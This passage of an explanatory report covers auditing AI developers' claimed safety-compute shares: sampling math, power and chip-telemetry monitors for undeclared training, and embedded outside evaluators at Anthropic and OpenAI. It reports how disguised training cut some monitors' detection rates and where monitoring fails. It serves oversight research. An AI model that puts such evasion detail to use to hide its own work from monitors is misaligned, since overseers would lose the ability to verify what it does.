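Weighting the sample by compute makes an auditor much more likely to catch a large mislabelled job. Suppose the safety label covers 200 jobs, and the company mislabelled only the largest, which used 20,000 of the 84,000 chip-hours. An auditor who picked 59 jobs without regard to size would miss it 70% of the time. With 59 draws weighted by compute, the chance of missing it would be about one in nine million.

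The auditor would read each job's code and data to see what the job did, and its plan to see what the researchers wanted to learn. A plan written before the job ran is better evidence than an explanation written for the auditor. The auditor would also check how the outputs were used. If only the product team used the results of an experiment labelled as safety, the label would need a good explanation. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and other intermediate outputs, which may make their work easier to audit than the same work by people.

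Suppose 5% of the chip-hours labelled as safety are mislabelled. Each draw then has a 95% chance of landing on a correct label, so the chance that all 59 do is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

That is just under 5%. If the auditor finds no errors in 59 draws, the result supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that less than 5% of the safety compute is mislabelled. To support a limit of p, the number of draws n must satisfy

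n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Largest mislabelled share to rule out | Draws needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula doesn't include the company's size, so a developer with a million chips needs no more draws than one with 10,000, although its jobs may take longer to understand.

If the auditor finds one error in the 59 draws, the limit rises from 5% to about 7.8%. To support the 5% limit with one error, the auditor needs 93 draws. The formula also applies only if the auditor recognises every wrong label. An auditor who overlooks one in five needs 74 draws with no error found, because a 5% rate of wrong labels then looks like 4%.

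The auditor also has to draw the sample from the compute reported as safety work, not from all research compute. If all 59 draws come from the 84,000 chip-hours reported as safety work and none is wrong, at least 79,800 of those chip-hours are safety work, so safety's share of research compute is at least 9.5%. If the draws come from all 840,000 research chip-hours, only about six of them would fall on reported safety work, and finding no errors would rule out only errors of 42,000 chip-hours or more. Safety's true share could then be little more than 5%, half of what the company reported.

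To find out whether the company had understated its safety work, the auditor would have to draw from the other 756,000 research chip-hours. If 59 draws turned up no safety work, safety's share could still be as high as 14.5%. This step isn't needed to check a pledge, because unreported safety work doesn't break the pledge, but it is needed to compare companies, because one may apply the label more cautiously than another.

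The company has to finalize its labels before the auditor chooses the numbers for the draw. Otherwise, it could correct only the jobs it expects the auditor to read. The main weaknesses of any check on a compute share are undeclared work, which isn't on the list and so can't be sampled, and misleading records, which may lead an auditor to accept a mislabelled job. Reconciling the total reduces the risk from undeclared work, and interviews with the people who ran the jobs can help with misleading records.

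### Recognising work from power and hardware readings

Some researchers want to check what chips are doing without relying on the company's records. A program can learn to recognise types of work from the electric current a chip draws or from readings inside the chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a single H200 while it trained models, ran finished ones or did other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips report about themselves. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's current during the work its operator had declared and during training, some of it disguised. Kimpson fitted a monitor to the declared work alone, then tested whether it would flag the training. Weiss and colleagues (2022) used technical records from an MIT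 computing cluster.

| Study | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Models of ten designs, from a dataset of over 3,000 jobs | 95% accuracy in telling the designs apart |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs on one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy in identifying training |
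| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one chip, with one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of undeclared training |

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their program on models it hadn't seen before, which makes the 97% more convincing. Results are worse when an operator tries to disguise the work. Kimpson reports that detection fell to 43% in the worst case for Rahman and Tajdari. For Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson reports that it fell to 48–88%, but that a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

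Kimpson's monitor caught all five types of disguised training in the study, but the operator didn't adapt the disguises to the monitor. Its reliability also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An inspector can catch some of these faults by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it.

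False alarms would be a bigger problem in a data centre than on one chip. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Real training also uses many chips at once, so a program could compare their readings before alerting anyone, but nobody has shown how well that would work on a large cluster.

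More detailed readings can be too slow to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a system called WAVE, which identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters inside the chip. Reading the counters added 1,200–5,300% overhead, far too much for continuous use.

None of these studies tried to distinguish safety research from capability research, and there is little reason to think the signals could. A researcher can run the same training program on examples meant to make a model more honest or on examples meant to make it better at chemistry, and the chip multiplies matrices of the same size in both cases.

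The signals could still catch some false descriptions, such as when a company says that a safety job only tested a finished model but the current shows training. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the readings may become harder to separate as training and inference grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI: Six Layers of Verification* (Baker et al., 2025) combines several kinds of evidence. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protected whistleblower channels. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the rest. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

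Baker and colleagues wrote about agreements between states, which may not trust each other with access to records or staff. The layers that rely on people are the most useful for checking a company's compute share, because they can provide evidence of what the compute was for. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's 2023 pledge came from employees who talked to Kahn.

### Evaluators inside the companies

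In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor key figures, including how the company allocates compute. OpenAI said it would match the commitment to embed evaluators.

The first arrangement at Anthropic is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

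This access should let evaluators reconcile scheduler logs with invoices and examine a sample of safety jobs, but it excludes customer data and model architecture. Without the architecture, evaluators may be unable to recalculate FLOP or repeat training, unless Anthropic gives them a parameter count or does the calculation under their supervision. They also can't use customer data to see what ran on the chips recorded as serving customers, so they would need to compare those chip hours with billing records.

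Evaluators with permanent access could also choose which weeks to measure. Anthropic's 6% comes from a single week in July. If METR picked several weeks at random after they had ended, Anthropic couldn't choose a flattering one, and an unusually large training run would distort the average less.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about auditing all of the company's safety practices, but checking a compute share is a much smaller job. Examining 59 draws at four hours each would take 236 hours, or about a working week for six people.

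Reviewers' independence is harder to ensure. CNA notes concerns that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and to disclose limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful for checking purpose, because a researcher may not want to contradict a label in front of a manager.

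### What METR examined in 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

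METR examined data on training compute in many areas, spending on inference by AI agents, and staff numbers, according to a list quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

But METR was studying how much progress had sped up, how much of the speedup was due to AI, and what might slow progress down. It wasn't checking how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, and its main findings neither support nor contradict the 6% figure. No outside evaluator appears to have published a check of that figure by late November. The assessment does show that Anthropic is willing to give outsiders some of the data such a check would need.

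Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The publication rules were also looser for Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

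### Secrecy and cost

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for evidence about why research is speeding up, but much weaker for a compute share. An evaluator could publish the definition of safety, the percentage of chip-hours left unexplained, the number of draws and the number of wrong labels. None of these would help a competitor train a better model. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive, and gives evaluators deep access partly for this reason. The evaluator could therefore confirm the claimed share while keeping the total number of chip-hours confidential.

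If a company won't let anyone read its code, confidential computing may eventually offer a partial substitute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes this technique, in which secure hardware lets a company prove specific facts about a job without revealing its code or data. The company could prove that a job used a certain amount of compute or a certain model, but someone would still need to read the plan to judge the job's purpose.

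The checks that take the least work give most of the assurance that a safety pledge needs. An auditor can reconcile the total mainly from records the company already keeps, and checking a sample of 59 draws takes about six weeks of one person's time. Repeating 5.9% of the invented company's final run would use 29,700 chip-hours, more than a third of what its safety experiments used that week. That is hard to justify unless the auditor doubts the size of a particular job. Fitting sensors to every chip makes more sense for an agreement between rival states, where inspectors may not have the access an employee has and a hidden training run would do more harm than a mislabelled experiment.
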